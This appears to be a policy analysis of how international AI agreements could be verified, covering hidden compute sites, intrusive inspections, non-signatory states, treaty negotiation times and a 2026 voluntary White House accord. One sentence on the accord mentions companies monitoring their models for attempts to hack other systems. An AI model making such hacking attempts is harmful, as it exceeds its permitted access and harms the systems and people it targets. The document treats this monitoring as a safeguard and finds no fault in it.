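Nobody knows how many months it would take to find a secret AI project, because no agreement has required such a search. Researchers have instead studied how small a project must be to escape notice. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and measured the size of hidden sites in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent.

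Four of the proposals ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table below shows the estimated time a hidden site would need to reach each limit if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak.

| H100-equivalents | How visible the site is | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 790 years |
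| 1,000 | Has cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Satellites can usually find it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

Under the loosest limit, a violator would need a very large site and most of a year to finish a banned run, so detecting it within six months could be soon enough. Under the strictest limit, a violator could finish a banned run within a month at a site too small for satellites to recognise. The resulting model would not rival today's best models, which took far more compute to train. But the compute needed for a given capability falls every year, so any limit has to fall with it.

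Satellites are less reliable at finding sites that their owners are trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Tracing chips to their owners helps, but the two estimate that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for. Their figure for what satellites can find comes from a single open-source analysis, which missed four sites below 10 megawatts and none above. Intelligence agencies may do better.

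Electricity use is another clue, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a state could generate the power covertly. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, and after five years at that rate, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts.

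Some checks do not depend on a site's size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of monitoring: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start using the last three fairly soon. A violator could probably evade the first three, which are technical, until researchers had made substantial progress on them.

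An agreement signed now would therefore rely heavily on people revealing what they know, which can take years. After the Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect after a family dispute.

Detection can be faster at a laboratory that cooperates. METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and internal data before it reported that the company's pace had roughly doubled. A violator gaining 15 points a year would gain about 3 points in that time. But METR was estimating the speed of work that Anthropic had chosen to show it, not searching for hidden work. Detection within a few months looks achievable at declared data centres that give similar access. At a hidden site, detection could take much longer than the leads last.

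### Inspections that reveal too much

Closer inspection shortens detection time, but it can also expose secrets unrelated to compliance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If the least monitoring that deters cheating is more than the inspected side can safely allow, the two sides can't agree.

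Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Iraq's belief that the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam. Between the world wars, the great powers' most successful agreement limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. The superpowers signed SALT I after they had become better at monitoring each other from outside.

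A large AI data centre is hard to hide, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Checking that may require access to the code, the training data or the weights, which a rival most wants to see. An inspector who learned a laboratory's methods could help a follower catch up, so inspections could erode the lead that a freeze was supposed to preserve.

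Baker and colleagues propose devices that would check a data centre's work without showing inspectors any models or code. These would ease the conflict, but they depend on technical monitoring that is not ready.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except violations, a deal would be possible however much a violator stood to gain, because the honest side would discover the cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This assumes that the honest side could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, but a laboratory that had reassigned its researchers and chips during a pause might not be able to. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in restarting brings the agreement's last workable date forward from month 19 to month 11.

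### Countries outside the agreement

If an agreement freezes frontier development, developers who never signed can overtake the signatories without violating it. If only American companies stopped, Chinese developers would reach the frozen level in six or seven months at the usual lag. They might need about a year if, as Gan assumes, their progress slowed as they had less left to copy.

A five-year agreement between America and China would leave out developers with far fewer chips, but they would have time to catch up well before it ended. By the catch-up formula, a developer with a hundredth of the compute used for the frozen models would match them after about 2.6 years if the compute required fell sixfold a year, or 1.5 years if it fell twentyfold.

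The compute required might fall more slowly if the parties also stopped publishing better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research itself. But outsiders could still build on existing open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

The parties would have considerable power over outsiders who need new chips. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. Controlling those supplies would require help from the governments that host these companies, and it would not affect chips that outsiders already own.

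### Talks that last longer than the lead

The SALT I talks took 30 months. Formal talks on New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, took about 11 months. They began in May 2009, and the two presidents signed the treaty on 8 April 2010. It took effect on 5 February 2011. Its negotiators could build on an earlier treaty's definitions and inspection rules, which negotiators of an AI agreement don't have.

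If a treaty took as long as New START, a frontier advancing 15 ECI points a year would gain about 14 points during the talks and about 26 by the time the treaty took effect. A party could make those gains legally, and they are much larger than the 7.5 points it would gain from six months of cheating. The prospect of a freeze could speed up the race, because each side would want to be as far ahead as possible when the freeze began.

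Governments could avoid this by freezing development provisionally when talks open, but they would have to do so before agreeing on inspections. They could also introduce the controls in stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an option in which states declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. That is very fast for arms control, though the proposal acknowledges that staging could give states more opportunities to hide chips.

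### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and a committee of the company's board oversees them.

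NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

Because the accord doesn't cap capability, a company that ignores it gains only the time and money it would have spent on the safeguards. If the safeguards delayed each model by a month, skipping them would gain the company about 1.25 points. That is small compared with the American lead over China, but it could matter between American companies, whose models hold first place for a median of seven weeks.

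Rivals might never discover such a breach, since they have no agreed standard to judge it by. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair when there is no common auditor. If rivals discovered a breach, they could stop complying too, but the accord gives them no way to punish it.

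Unlike a freeze, the accord lets every company keep developing its models, so rivals catch up with a violator as quickly as they would have without it. For the same reason, the accord does little to slow the race. It also places no obligations on Chinese developers.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. At 15 points a year, the frontier advances about 5 points in that time.
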